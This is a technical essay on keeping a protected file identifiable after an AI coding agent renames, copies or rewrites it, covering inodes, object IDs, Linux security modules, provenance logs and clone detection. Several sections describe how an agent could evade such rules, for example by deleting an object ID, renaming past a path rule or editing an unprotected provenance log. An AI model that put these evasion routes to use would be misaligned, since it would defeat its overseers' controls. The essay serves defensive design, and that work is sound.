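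DragonFly BSD's file system, HAMMER, keeps old versions of each file but ties them to the inode, so it can miss the match when an editor saves by replacing the file with a new one. In *HAMMER history friendly backup tool*, Kusumi (2016) traced how Vim saved `hammer.h`. Vim renamed the file to `hammer.h~` and created a new `hammer.h`, which had none of the old file's history.

Coding agents vary as much as editors in how they write files. The open-source agent OpenClaw writes a temporary file in the same directory and renames it into place, according to the release notes in *fix: harden fs-safe write boundary checks*. It then rechecks the inode and hard links and logs a security warning if a check fails. Atomwrite, a file-writing tool for language-model agents, also replaces ordinary files, but since *atomwrite 0.1.12* (2026) it has written in place if the file has several hard links or the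 path is a symbolic link. Writing in place is not crash-safe, according to a comment in the source code of *atomwrite 0.1.13*.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one exact string with another, and its Write tool overwrites a file with complete new content. The documentation doesn't specify whether either tool keeps the file's inode. A user can check by comparing the inode number printed by `ls -i` before and after an edit.

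Whether a file keeps its inode also depends on how an agent renames it. In the code editor Zed, the description of the agent's *edit file tool* includes an instruction to rename files with `mv` in the terminal, which keeps the inode if the file stays on the same file system. Some patch formats let a model edit and move a file in one step. If the tool applies such a patch by writing a new file and deleting the old one, the moved file has a new inode.

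### Reused numbers, generation numbers and file handles

When someone deletes a file, the file system can give its inode number to a new one. An example in the Linux man page *open_by_handle_at(2)* deletes a file with inode number 4072121 and immediately creates another, which gets the same number. A rule that stored that number would treat the new file as the protected one.

In the running example, if the agent makes a reworded copy of `config/service.conf` and deletes the original, the freed inode number might go to a harmless build log, which the agent then can't open. When an editor saves by replacing the file, the first save frees the old number and the second may reuse it, so the rule can fail after the first save and work again after the second.

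File systems prevent this confusion with a generation number, which they store in the inode and change when they reuse the inode for a new file. Linux makes this number available through file handles, short values that the file system can later use to find a file. A program gets a handle by passing a path to `name_to_handle_at`. In *Re: For review* (2014), a mailing-list discussion of the manual page, the kernel developer Neil Brown described a generic handle made of a 32-bit inode number and a 32-bit generation number. Christoph Hellwig, another kernel developer, questioned whether Linux used it for the file systems Brown had listed. If a file system chooses 32-bit generation numbers at random, a new file that reuses an inode number has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting the old file's handle.

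In the manual's example, the program stored a handle to a file, which was then deleted and recreated with the same name, content and inode number. The program's attempt to open the new file with the old handle failed with a stale handle error.

A protection tool can compare handles without opening any files. According to the manual, it can compare handles obtained at different times and from different paths, as it must to recognise a renamed file. Opening a file by its handle requires the `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` privilege, but lets the tool reach the protected file without knowing its new name. Linux's fanotify monitoring interface can also include handles in its reports of file activity.

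Some file systems, including various network file systems, don't provide handles. The mount ID that Linux returns with a handle is temporary, so a tool should store the file system's permanent UUID instead. Since Linux 6.13, programs can request a "connectable" handle, but a tool that follows renames should not request one because it may stop working when the file moves to another directory.

NTFS, the standard Windows file system, builds the same safeguard into its 64-bit file references. The lower 48 bits are the number of the file's record in a central table, and the upper 16 bits are a sequence number that NTFS increases each time it reuses the record. An old reference can match a new file only after NTFS has reused the same record about 65,000 times.

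Generation and sequence numbers prevent false matches when an inode number or file ID is reused, but they don't help when a program saves by replacing the old file with a new one. The stored handle correctly fails to match the new file.

### Several names for one inode

A rule that stores a file's inode number or handle covers all of the file's hard links, whereas a rule that stores an exact path covers only one name. If the agent runs `ln config/service.conf notes.txt`, the inode rule matches the file under both names.

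Saving by replacement then leaves the names referring to different files. GNU Emacs' *Backup Copying* explains that when Emacs renames the old file to make a backup, the file's other names refer to the backup. After the save, `config/service.conf` contains the new text, while `notes.txt` and the backup contain the old text. A rule that stored the original inode number still protects the old text but not the current settings. If Emacs makes the backup by copying the old file instead, `config/service.conf` and `notes.txt` both contain the new text, and the rule covers both. Emacs has an option to use copying only for files with several names.

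An inode doesn't list its file's names, so finding them normally means searching the whole file system. On XFS, a common Linux file system, one function takes a file's handle and lists every name of the file, along with the inode and generation number of the directory that holds each name (Linux man-pages, *handle(3)*).

Hard links can also cause false matches. For example, the JavaScript package manager pnpm stores each library file once and can hard-link it into many projects. If a user protects such a file in one project by its inode, the rule also applies to it in the others. This is correct if the rule is meant to protect the stored object, but not if it is meant to protect only the path in one project.

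### Object IDs in Windows

Microsoft gave NTFS a file identifier that doesn't depend on the path, called an object ID, so that Windows shortcuts would still work after someone moved a document. According to Microsoft's *Distributed Link Tracking and Object Identifiers*, an object ID is an optional attribute that uniquely identifies a file on one volume, which is a disk or part of a disk with its own file system. A file keeps its ID when it is renamed, backed up or restored, but a copy doesn't get the same ID because each ID must be unique on the volume.

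Most files don't need an object ID and may not have one. According to Microsoft's *File Systems*, Windows adds one when a file becomes the target of a shortcut or of an OLE link, which connects one document to another. A protection tool can also create one. When a program saves with the Windows function `ReplaceFile`, the replacement keeps the old file's object ID, so the ID can still identify the file after a safe-save changes its file reference.

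According to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a file gets a new random object ID when it moves to another volume. Distributed Link Tracking, a Windows service, can still find the file because the service on the user's computer reports the move to a server in the organisation's network, and other computers can look up the new location there. Tracking works best within one Windows domain, a group of centrally managed computers. It does not work for removable media or volumes with the older FAT file system, and the server limits how much it stores about past moves.

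If a shortcut's target is missing, Windows can also search for a likely replacement using the last known path, creation date, size, name and extension, starting in nearby directories. It could pick an unrelated file with similar properties. That mistake is minor for a shortcut, because the user can close the wrong document, but a protection rule that moves to the wrong file leaves the right one exposed without anyone noticing.

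The object ID can also be removed. Microsoft's *Fsutil* documents a command that can set or delete object IDs and warns that doing so can cause data loss. An agent can therefore evade a rule that stores only the object ID with one operation and without changing the file's contents, just as it can evade a path rule. To prevent this, a protection tool would have to deny the agent permission to run that operation.

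### Document IDs in Apple's kernel

Apple's systems give one identifier to the stored file and another to the document, which a user thinks of as the same file from one save to the next. In *documentIdentifierKey description*, an Apple engineer explains that both identifiers survive renames, edits in place and restarts on HFS+ and APFS, Apple's main file systems. A safe-save, which writes a new file, may change the file identifier, but the document identifier passes to the new file.

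The kernel, the core of the operating system, has to recognise a safe-save from a series of ordinary file operations. Apple's *doc_tombstone.c* (2015) contains the code for this:

1. When a tracked document loses its name because a program renames or deletes it, the kernel stores a record called a tombstone. It contains the parent directory, the old name and the document ID.
2. The kernel attaches the tombstone to the thread, the strand of the running program that carried out the operation.
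3. If the same thread then puts a file at the same name in the same directory, the kernel passes the document ID to the new file.

A thread can hold only one tombstone, and some programs rename the old file more than once while saving. The kernel therefore keeps the existing tombstone when the name being changed begins with `atmp` or ends in `.bak` or `.tmp`. A code comment mentions AutoCAD, a drawing program, as a reason. If a program renames `plan.dwg` to `atmp1` and then to `plan.bak` before it writes a new `plan.dwg`, the kernel ignores `atmp1` at the second rename and keeps the tombstone for `plan.dwg`, so the new drawing can still receive the ID.

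The tombstone contains no information about the text, so the kernel can't distinguish a new version from an unrelated file. If one thread moves `config/service.conf` to an archive and creates different settings under the old name, the document ID passes to the new settings. If the agent runs `mv` and then writes the new file with a separate program, different threads perform the two steps and the ID stays with the archived file. The first result suits a rule that protects the path and the second suits one that protects the stored object, but which one occurs depends on how the software works.

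A file has a document ID only if it has the `UF_TRACKED` flag, which applications or parts of the system set when they need it. A protection tool would have to set the flag before the first save.

The table applies these identifiers to the running example, assuming that `config/service.conf` has an object ID or document ID and stays on one volume.

| What the agent does | Inode with generation number | Apple document ID | NTFS object ID |
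|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | match | match | match |
| Renames it and edits any number of lines in place | match | match | match |
| Renames it and saves the edits by replacement | miss | match if one thread does the save | match if the program uses `ReplaceFile` |
| Moves it, and another file takes its name | matches the moved file | matches the new file if one thread does both, otherwise the moved file | matches the moved file |
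| Copies it | matches the original only | matches the original only | matches the original only |
| Rewords it under a new name and deletes the original | miss | miss | miss |

The 30-line, 60-line and re-indented versions all belong in the same two rows, because the amount of changed text makes no difference. For a copy, only comparing the content or logging the copying can help.

### SELinux labels and AppArmor paths

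An operating system can also store a protection label with the file. SELinux, a security module of the Linux kernel, labels every file and running program. The most important part of the label is usually the type, and a central policy lists which types of program may use which types of file. Most Linux file systems store the label as an extended attribute, which is extra data attached to the inode. If an administrator gives `config/service.conf` the type `protected_t` and the policy doesn't let the agent read that type, the agent can't read the file under any name.

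AppArmor, another Linux security module, identifies files by path. Its profile for a program lists the paths that the program may read, write or execute, and a line such as `deny /srv/app/config/service.conf rw,` forbids reading and writing at that path. When the program opens a file, the kernel works out the file's current path and compares it with the profile.

Developers argued for years over whether path rules belonged in the kernel. Critics of AppArmor pointed out that one file can have several paths, through hard links or because the same directory is mounted in two places. A program might then have access to a file under one name but not another. Renaming a confidential file also changes its protection, even though its content is just as confidential. A label is attached to the file itself, so the same protection applies under every name.

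AppArmor's defenders replied that a file is often important because of its name. Linux programs look for password hashes in `/etc/shadow`, so any file at that path needs protection, including a replacement that a program has just created. A path rule covers the replacement immediately, while under a label-based system the new file has the right label only if the program saving it copies the old label or the policy assigns the right one. Path rules also work on file systems that can't store labels, and administrators find them easier to read.

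A file can lose its label when a program replaces it with a new file. For example, the function that Cargo, Rust's package manager, uses to replace files copies only the original's permission bits to the new file, according to its source code. The new file gets whatever SELinux label the policy assigns to files created in that directory.

The standard commands treat SELinux labels as follows:

| Command | Resulting label |
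|---|---|
| `mv` within one file system | the file keeps its label |
| `mv -Z` | the file gets the default label for its new location |
| `cp` to a new name | the copy gets the label for new files there, often based on the directory's |
| `cp --preserve=context` | the copy gets the original's label |
| `cp` over an existing file | the existing file keeps its own label |

If a user copies `config/service.conf` into a public directory, the copy usually gets a label that allows more access. The agent can't make that copy itself if the policy forbids it to read the original, but a colleague or a build script can. If someone instead moves a web page from a home directory to a web server's directory, the page keeps its old label and the web server can't read it. Administrators solve this with `restorecon`, which resets labels from a table of path patterns. Running it after a rename can therefore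 remove the protection that the original label provided.

SELinux and AppArmor can both restrict renaming. An SELinux policy has separate permissions for renaming, linking and deleting a file, and AppArmor checks the old and new paths when a restricted program moves a file. But a program that these rules don't restrict can still move the file. Its SELinux label still covers it after the move, but an AppArmor rule for the old path no longer does.

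Linux accepted both approaches, adding SELinux in 2003 and AppArmor in 2010. AppArmor is better for protecting the live settings at a fixed path, and SELinux is better for protecting a confidential file that may move. Neither detects the same text in a newly created file.

### Landlock's limit on moves

Landlock, a third Linux security module, lets an ordinary program restrict itself and any program it starts, without an administrator's help. This suits a coding agent, since the agent's software can apply the restrictions before running a command. The program opens a directory and sets a rule listing what it may still do with the files below it. The rule stays with that directory even if someone renames it.

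The agent's rights to a file depend on the directories above it, so moving the file can change them. Suppose the agent may read and write in `archive/` but may only rename and delete files in `config/`. If it could move `service.conf` from `config/` into `archive/`, it could read the file. The first version of Landlock, released with Linux 5.13 in 2021, prevented this by refusing every rename or hard link from one directory to another.

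That also blocked harmless moves, so Linux 5.19 added a separate right, `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER`, in 2022. A restricted program can now move or link a file between directories only if both directories have this right and the file gains no access rights in its new location. In the example, Linux still blocks moving `service.conf` into `archive/`, but it would allow a move to a directory with the same or fewer rights, provided the agent may create files there.

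When Landlock blocks such a move, it can return the error for a move between file systems, and `mv` then tries to copy the file instead. If the agent isn't allowed to read the original, the copy fails too. If the rule forbids only changes, the agent can copy the file into `archive/` and edit the copy, but the original stays protected as long as the agent isn't allowed to write to it or delete it.

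Landlock rules only grant access, so a user can't allow a whole directory and exclude one file in it. The user has to keep the protected file outside the permitted directories or list the permitted files one by one. The restrictions don't apply to other programs, which can still move the file into a directory where the agent has access.

### Preventing the rename

Another approach is to block renames of the file, so that its path remains a reliable key. Making the file read-only is not enough, because renaming or deleting a file on Linux normally requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself. An agent that can write to `config/` can therefore rename `service.conf` even if it can't edit the file.

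The immutable flag, which an administrator sets with `chattr +i`, closes this gap on file systems such as ext4 and XFS. Nobody can then edit, rename or delete the file or give it another hard link. The administrator account, root, normally has the privilege needed to remove the flag, so the flag offers little protection against an agent running as root. Someone can also rename the directory `config/`, which changes the file's path but leaves the flag in place. For a log that a program is still writing to, `chattr +a` allows new entries at the end and blocks all other changes, including a rename.

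The immutable flag also blocks legitimate edits. To change a port number, the user has to remove the flag, edit the file and set the flag again. If the editor saves by replacing the file, the user has to set the flag on the new file, because the original flag belonged to the old inode.

A read-only mount offers similar protection when the agent is sandboxed. The user exposes a file or directory to the agent at a certain path, and the kernel blocks any change made through that mount. The agent can't rename a file out of it either, because a rename can't cross mounts. The protection covers only access through the mount, so the agent must not also have a writable path to the same file.

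File replacement is again a problem when a single file is mounted. *Editing mounted file with vim on host causes I/O error in vim* compares Docker on Linux and macOS and reports that on Linux, editing a mounted file with Vim outside the container gave the file a new inode, and the mount didn't update. An agent in the container would still see the old settings. The advice in that discussion is to mount the parent directory, which also gives access to the new file. For `config/service.conf`, this means making all of `config/` read-only, including any files there that the agent needs to edit.

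The agent can still read a file protected by the immutable flag or a read-only mount and write its text elsewhere. To prevent reading, the user must keep the file out of the sandbox or deny the agent read access to it.

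## Provenance logs

When an agent reads a protected file and writes its text elsewhere, the new file has its own inode and, after enough rewording, shares little or no text with the original. The remaining connection is that one program read the first file and then wrote the second. A provenance log records these reads and writes as they happen. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, trace the term "provenance" to the documents that describe the origin and ownership of a work of art.

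### From events to a graph

A provenance graph has a node for each file and each process (a running program), and edges for the events that connect them. A recorder in the operating system can build one as follows:

1. When a process reads a file, the recorder adds an edge from the file to the process.
2. When a process writes a file, the recorder adds an edge from the process to the file.
3. When someone renames a file, the recorder adds an edge from the old name to the new one.
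4. To check a file, a tool looks for a path of edges that leads to it from the protected file. If there is one, the file counts as derived.

Copying needs no separate rule because `cp` reads one file and writes another. In published systems, the arrows usually point the other way, from a file to its sources, but the paths are the same.

The order of events determines which files could contain protected data. Suppose a build script writes `build.log`, then reads `config/service.conf`, then writes `summary.txt`. Only `summary.txt` can contain anything from `config/service.conf`, but if the script has a single node, a path leads from `config/service.conf` to both output files. Recorders therefore start a new node, called a version, when new data reaches a file or process. Versions also prevent loops. Without them, a program that reads a file and writes the result back would make the file its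 own ancestor.

The table traces three actions from the running example.

| What the agent does | Events in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the file, and another file takes its name | a rename, then a new file at the old path | matches the moved file, and the new file only if its writer had read the protected one |
| Copies it | `cp` reads the original and writes the copy | matches both |
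| Rewords it under a new name and deletes the original | the agent reads the original, writes the new file and deletes the original | matches the reworded file |

The log matches the reworded file because the agent's process read the original first, provided the recorder keeps the original's node after the deletion. The versions with 30 or 60 changed lines and the re-indented version match too, since the log doesn't depend on how much text changed. Files from editors that save by replacement also match, because the editor read the old file before writing the new one.

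Evasion therefore depends on which events go unrecorded, not on how many bytes change. One unrecorded event is enough if it is the only link between the two files. An edge shows that data could have passed, not that it did. If the agent reads `config/service.conf` and then writes an unrelated shopping list, the list still counts as derived from that file.

### Renames that users record

The simplest provenance log is a version control system that lets users report renames. In Mercurial, `hg mv config/service.conf archive/service.conf` moves the file, and the next commit stores the old path and version along with the new file. `hg copy` does the same for copies. If the agent moves the file this way and changes 60 lines before committing, Mercurial still connects the two versions, while git's default comparison misses the rename.

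If the agent renames a file with plain `mv`, Mercurial reports the old path as missing and the new one as unknown. The user can record the rename afterwards with `hg mv --after`, or use `hg addremove --similarity` to have Mercurial guess it from how similar the files are.

*Current Concepts in Version Control Systems* (Baudiš, 2009) gives arguments for both approaches. When renames are recorded, a file's history continues automatically under its old name, and a merge can apply changes from one branch to a file that another branch has renamed. But merging may take longer as the project's history grows, and if the system also records copies, it is unclear which copy should receive a change.

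Git's developers chose not to record renames because they wanted to track content in smaller units than files, and because a recorded rename could be wrong and would stay in the history. Git can instead search for the commits that added or removed a string, which helps when someone moves a passage between files. Baudiš, a former git developer, called git's approach "somewhat controversial".

He also describes a third method, from the version control system GNU Arch, which can recognise a moved file by a unique tag inside it. The tag survives a rename and any edit that doesn't change it, but anyone who can edit the file can remove the tag.

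For a protection rule, a recorded rename is better evidence than a similarity score, but it relies on the agent to report its own moves. Developers often forget to record renames even when they have nothing to hide, as Steidl and colleagues found in Subversion projects. A user can also record a rename between two unrelated files by mistake, which creates a false match. Neither Mercurial nor git records who read a file, so neither can connect the reworded version to the original.

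### Recording the whole system

An operating system can record these events without the agent's cooperation. PASS, an early example for Linux, intercepts the calls programs make to the kernel. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues explain it in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (2006) with the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of `a` and saves them in `b`. When `sort` starts, PASS records the program, its arguments and its environment. When `sort` reads `a`, PASS adds a reference to `a` to the process's record. When `sort` writes `b`, PASS attaches that record to `b`.

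One of the researchers had set his delete command to move files into a garbage directory, and several deleted files turned up in the directory for his public web pages. His computer wasn't running PASS, and it took him nearly half an hour to discover that a symbolic link connected the two directories. The PASS log would have shown that the files had moved there from their original locations.

In the first tests, the history of `b` also included `mount`, the program that attaches disks, although nobody had used it for sorting. It appeared because `mount` writes a list of attached disks that the standard C library often reads. The record was correct but useless to most users, so the team wrote a tool to remove such files from the history. A protection rule has the same problem if many programs read the protected file at startup.

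Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) records more kinds of events, including network traffic and messages between processes. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (2015), Bates, Tian and colleagues placed more than 170 recording points in the kernel, each directly after an existing security check. LPM therefore records only permitted actions, and a failed attempt to read a protected file appears in the security log instead. The kernel blocks any action that LPM can't record.

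The same team used the log to stop confidential data from leaving a computer. A rule lists one or more source files and a destination. Before sending a file, the transfer program looks up all the file's ancestors and blocks the transfer if they include every source in the rule. For example, a company can allow transfers of files made from either a list of names or a list of birth dates, but block files made from both.

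Bates and colleagues compared the provenance rule with Spider, a program that searches for patterns such as social security numbers. Spider detected a file of such numbers but not the compressed version, while the provenance rule detected both. Pattern matching also can't distinguish real numbers from invented test data in the same format, whereas a log shows where each file came from.

CamFlow, the system by Pasquier and colleagues, is easier to maintain because it changes 9 existing kernel files, compared with 87 for PASS and 74 for LPM. It can also follow a single file instead of recording everything. If a user lists `config/service.conf` under the `propagate` setting, CamFlow tracks every process that receives data from the file, every file those processes then write, and so on. It can attach a number, called a taint, to each of these processes and files. A tool then only has to check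 for the taint, which takes the same time however large the log is.

CamFlow stores the mark for an exact path in the file's extended attributes, as SELinux does with its labels, so a rename doesn't remove it. Unlike an SELinux label, the taint also passes to new files that a program writes after reading the original.

The table shows how much recording slowed down two common tests.

| System | Compiling the Linux kernel | Simulated mail server |
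|---|---|---|
| PASS | 10.5% | not tested in 2006 |
| LPM | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| CamFlow, recording everything | 2% | 11% |
| CamFlow, recording selectively | 0% | 6% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each team used different hardware and a different kernel. Bates and colleagues report an overhead of 15.6 per cent for compiling with PASS, 1.5 times the PASS team's own figure. The overhead also depends heavily on the workload. PASS more than tripled the time to create 2,500 small files, from 0.91 to 3.02 seconds, but added only 6 seconds to a biologist's 309-second analysis. In tests of server programs, CamFlow's largest slowdown was 22 per cent, for one operation of the Redis database. Some individual system calls slowed down more, and looking up a file's size and permissions took twice as long. The overhead would probably have little noticeable effect on a coding agent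 that compiles programs and edits source files.

Storage is a bigger problem. One kernel compilation, which took about ten minutes, produced 3.7 gigabytes of raw LPM records. Compression reduced them to 450 megabytes, but a tool can't search the compressed form efficiently. Held in memory as a graph, the records had 6.5 million nodes and took up 1.6 gigabytes. The slowest search of the graph, for a file with 17,696 ancestors, took only 21 milliseconds. A log that covers months would be far larger, and searches would slow down as it grew.

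### Dependency explosion

Most false matches come from long-running programs. The recorder logs a program's reads and writes but not what happens in its memory, so it has to treat each output as dependent on everything the program has read so far. Researchers call this dependency explosion. For example, if a text editor opens `config/service.conf` in the morning and stays open, every file the user saves in it later that day is treated as derived from `config/service.conf`.

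*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged case that closely resembles the protected-file problem. An employee opens three secret files and two web pages in the editor Vim. He copies text from one secret file into one of the pages and adds a link to that page on the other. Later he downloads the secret text from home. Based on an ordinary log, both pages may contain text from all three secret files, and any of 38 network connections may have carried the text out.

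Timestamps don't help identify which secret files the user copied from, because he opened all the files at the start. The last secret file Vim read before saving the pages wasn't one he had copied from. Recording which part of a file a program reads doesn't help either, since Vim reads and writes whole files.

Their system, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units. Long-running programs usually wait for an event, such as a keystroke or a network request, handle it and wait again. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs and found this loop in all of them. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit with its own node:

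1. It runs the program on typical tasks to find the loops that handle events.
2. It finds the instructions through which one unit passes data to another, such as storing copied text in memory and reading it back. It ignores memory that every unit uses, such as a shared buffer for log messages.
3. It modifies the program so that it logs the start of each unit and each transfer between units.
4. When searching the graph, it includes only the units that a chain of transfers connects.

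In the Vim case, BEEP correctly connected one secret file to one web page and one network connection, and the graph shrank from 51 edges to 6. In a broader test, a volunteer used a computer for 24 hours, and the researchers traced the origins of 100 randomly chosen files. For 74 of them, the ordinary graph was more than ten times larger than BEEP's. On average, a graph contained 188 files without BEEP and 18 with it. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4 per cent and enlarged the logs by 12 per cent on average.

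For the 100 files, the test measured only the size of the graphs. A smaller graph is better only if the files it leaves out are unrelated, and the researchers checked this only in their staged cases. BEEP can miss a transfer if the trial runs never used the part of the program that makes it, and a derived file can then go undetected.

Threads are a less reliable way to divide a process. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) extends CamFlow to record threads separately, but threads still share the process's memory. In Firefox, one thread may load a page and another save the file, and programs often reuse a thread for unrelated requests. *MPI*, a later alternative to BEEP, avoids the trial runs by having developers mark a program's tasks in its source code. It reports that the resulting graphs were cleaner than BEEP's and took less time and space.

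A program can also report which of its outputs came from which inputs. When the image tool `mogrify` converts `a.png` and `b.png` in one run, LPM links both new images to both originals. Bates and colleagues changed the tool to report which image came from which. LPM accepts such reports only from programs whose content hash is on an approved list, since an untrusted program could report false links.

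### When the process is a language model

A coding agent also runs in a loop. It sends the conversation so far to a language model, receives a reply, carries out any tool call in it and adds the result to the conversation. Treating each tool call as a unit removes few false matches, because the text that the model receives, called its context, usually includes the results of earlier calls, and the model can use any of it.

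If the agent reads `config/service.conf` in the tenth of 50 tool calls and writes 20 files in the remaining 40, all 20 count as derived from it, even if only one contains any of its settings. In Vim, BEEP could detect the copied text passing through memory. In a language model, every word of the context can influence every word of the output, so there is no separate transfer to detect. A tool could repeat a step without the protected file and compare the results, but this requires another model call, and a model's answers can vary between runs even when the input is the same.

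The model also often runs on another company's computers. The local recorder then logs only a network connection, so it must treat each reply as dependent on everything the agent has sent.

One solution is to keep confidential data out of the main model's context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to stop hidden instructions in emails or web pages from taking control of an agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from the data. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

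When the program combines two values, the result has the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both may read it. A policy checks these sources and permissions before each tool call. If the program puts the port number from `config/service.conf` into a sentence, the protected file is still among the sentence's sources. It is not among the sources of a file that the program fills from other values.

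CaMeL, which defends agents against hidden instructions, completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle email, banking and similar work. An agent without this defence completed 84 per cent. A rule that protects files could block more or fewer legitimate tasks than CaMeL does.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, which labels each piece of data for confidentiality and trustworthiness. Combined data gets the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest trust label among its sources, so a summary of a public file and a secret file is secret. FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable without showing it to the main model, so the result doesn't raise the label of the whole conversation. A separate model can answer questions about the hidden text.

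If labels can only become stricter, they will eventually cover almost everything an agent produces, so someone has to decide when a result may have a lower label. For example, the number of lines in `config/service.conf` is probably harmless, but the combining rule makes it as confidential as the passwords in the file.

Microsoft uses a similar rule for documents that its Copilot assistant creates. According to the company's documentation on sensitivity labels, a new document inherits the label of the file it is based on, or the highest-priority label if it is based on several labelled files. This is simple enough for ordinary office work, but the label applies to the whole document, so a long report that takes one harmless sentence from a confidential file is as restricted as that file.

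### Events missing from the log

A log can't show what happened before it began. If a colleague copied `config/service.conf` last month and the user starts recording today, the log won't connect the copy to the original. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues call such missing history opaque provenance. It also arises when a file comes from another computer or from a disk without provenance recording. PASS then stores whatever details are available, such as the file's source and a hash of its content, and lets users add notes.

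The history also breaks if someone sends a file to another computer and gets it back. If both computers use LPM, it can keep the history connected by adding a digital signature to every network packet. In the LPM team's test, this reduced the data rate from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second. Using one signature for every ten packets raised the rate to about 1,600.

Some information moves without producing an event that the recorder can log. Programs can signal to each other through the timing of their actions, and a person can read a password on the screen and type it into another file. Processes can also share memory, where the kernel doesn't intercept each read and write. CamFlow therefore treats data as passing through shared memory whenever a process using it receives or sends anything, which avoids missed matches but adds false ones. Pasquier and colleagues also cite research showing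 that the kernel's security checks, which CamFlow relies on, may not cover every flow of data, and later versions of CamFlow include a correction.

Users create further gaps when they limit the log to save space. A ban on reading only requires a record of everything that flows out of the protected file, so CamFlow's selective mode is suitable as long as its filters don't exclude a relevant type of event. Deleting old records is riskier. If the agent copies `config/service.conf` to a temporary file, copies that file again and then deletes it, the temporary file's record is the only link between the original and the second copy.

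### Protecting the log from the agent

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. Many agents run under the user's account and can change any file the user can, including a log in the project directory. Removing a single entry, such as the one for reading the protected file, may break the recorded link between that file and its new name.

LPM records events in the kernel and passes them to a separate program for storage. Bates and colleagues wrote a 135-line SELinux policy to protect that program and its data from other processes. A security chip checks at startup that the computer is running the right kernel. Because the kernel blocks any action it can't record, overloading the recorder stops the computer instead of leaving a gap in the log.

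A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the previous one. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means that the program joins the two values before hashing them. In a log of 1,000 entries, changing entry 500 changes its own hash and the 500 after it. Removing or inserting an entry has the same effect.

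The chain alone doesn't protect a log that the agent can write to, because the agent could change an entry and recalculate the 501 hashes almost instantly. Someone has to keep the latest hash where the agent can't change it, such as on another computer. A tool can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the saved hash. If the recorder sends the hash after every 100 entries, up to 99 recent entries can be unprotected. Sending each hash immediately avoids this but requires a constant connection.

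Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture uses the same idea for its list of program hashes. It keeps the running hash in a register of the security chip. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so if someone edits the stored list, it no longer matches the register.

A chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls an ordinary program's log can still add false entries at the end, delete the whole chain or switch the recording off. A hash on another computer reveals the deletion but can't restore the entries, so the recorder should send the entries there too.

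The copy then needs protection from readers as well. PASS stores each program's arguments and environment, which often contain passwords and access keys. File names and connections can also be confidential. In an example from Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, an employee may read their performance review, but the record of who contributed to it must stay secret.

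## What remains to match after an AI agent rewrites part of a file

Once an agent has read a protected file, a provenance log marks every file the agent writes afterwards as derived from it. To find out which of those files still contain protected content, a tool has to compare them with the original, and how much still matches depends on how the agent rewrote it.

### From small edits to regeneration

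Researchers who study copied code call two similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) gives the usual definitions, which it takes from Svajlenko and colleagues (2014):

- Type 1: the code is identical except for white space, layout and comments.
- Type 2: names and literal values, such as numbers and quoted strings, may differ as well.
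- Type 3: the code is similar, but some statements differ.
- Type 4: the code is different but does the same thing.

There is no sharp boundary between type 3 and type 4 code clones. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) lists the similarity bands that researchers use instead. Type 3 clones are very strong at 90 per cent or more, strong from 70 up to 90, and moderate from 50 up to 70. Below 50 per cent, weak type 3 clones and type 4 clones share one band.

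The table lists common rewrites and what each leaves for a tool to match.

| What the agent does | Clone type | Lines, as git counts them | Passages of 25 characters | Sequence of code elements | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a few values | 2 | all but the edited lines | most | all | may change |
| Reformats the file | 1 | few or none | nearly all, once the tool removes white space | all | same in most languages |
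| Renames variables throughout | 2 | only lines without those names | those that contain none of the names | all | same |
| Reorders or restructures statements | 3 | moved lines, but not rewritten ones | those in unchanged statements | shorter runs | same if the agent is careful |
| Writes new code for the same task | 4 | almost none | almost none | short, common runs | same |

A deeper rewrite doesn't always get a lower similarity score from git. Re-indenting `config/service.conf` lowers the score to 0. Reversing its lines leaves the score at 100, even though the new order may change how the service behaves.

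The sequence of code elements survives the most kinds of editing, but it identifies configuration files poorly. A tool that ignores names and values can barely distinguish `config/service.conf` from any other list of 100 settings in the same format, and it would treat all files with a single access key as the same file. The values it ignores are usually the confidential part of such files.

Comments can survive a rewrite of the code around them. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) examined type 4 clones, which are pairs of functions that do the same thing with different code, in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. In 16 per cent of them, the two functions used different algorithms. The code in these pairs had a mean similarity of 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comments 0.894. A tool that strips comments before comparing files therefore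 loses some evidence. Similar comments don't prove a common origin, though, because developers also copy standard wording.

### Ordinary refactoring breaks matches too

Programmers often refactor working code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does. In the most common pattern in the Solidity study, which accounted for 22 per cent of clones, two functions did the same work, but one did it all itself and the other called several smaller functions. Developers usually split functions this way to make them easier to read and maintain.

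JPlag, which teachers use to find copied programming assignments, reduces each program to a sequence of tokens. Each token is a type of code element, such as "loop start" or "assign", so renaming variables does not affect the score. JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignoring those below a minimum length because very short runs occur in almost any program.

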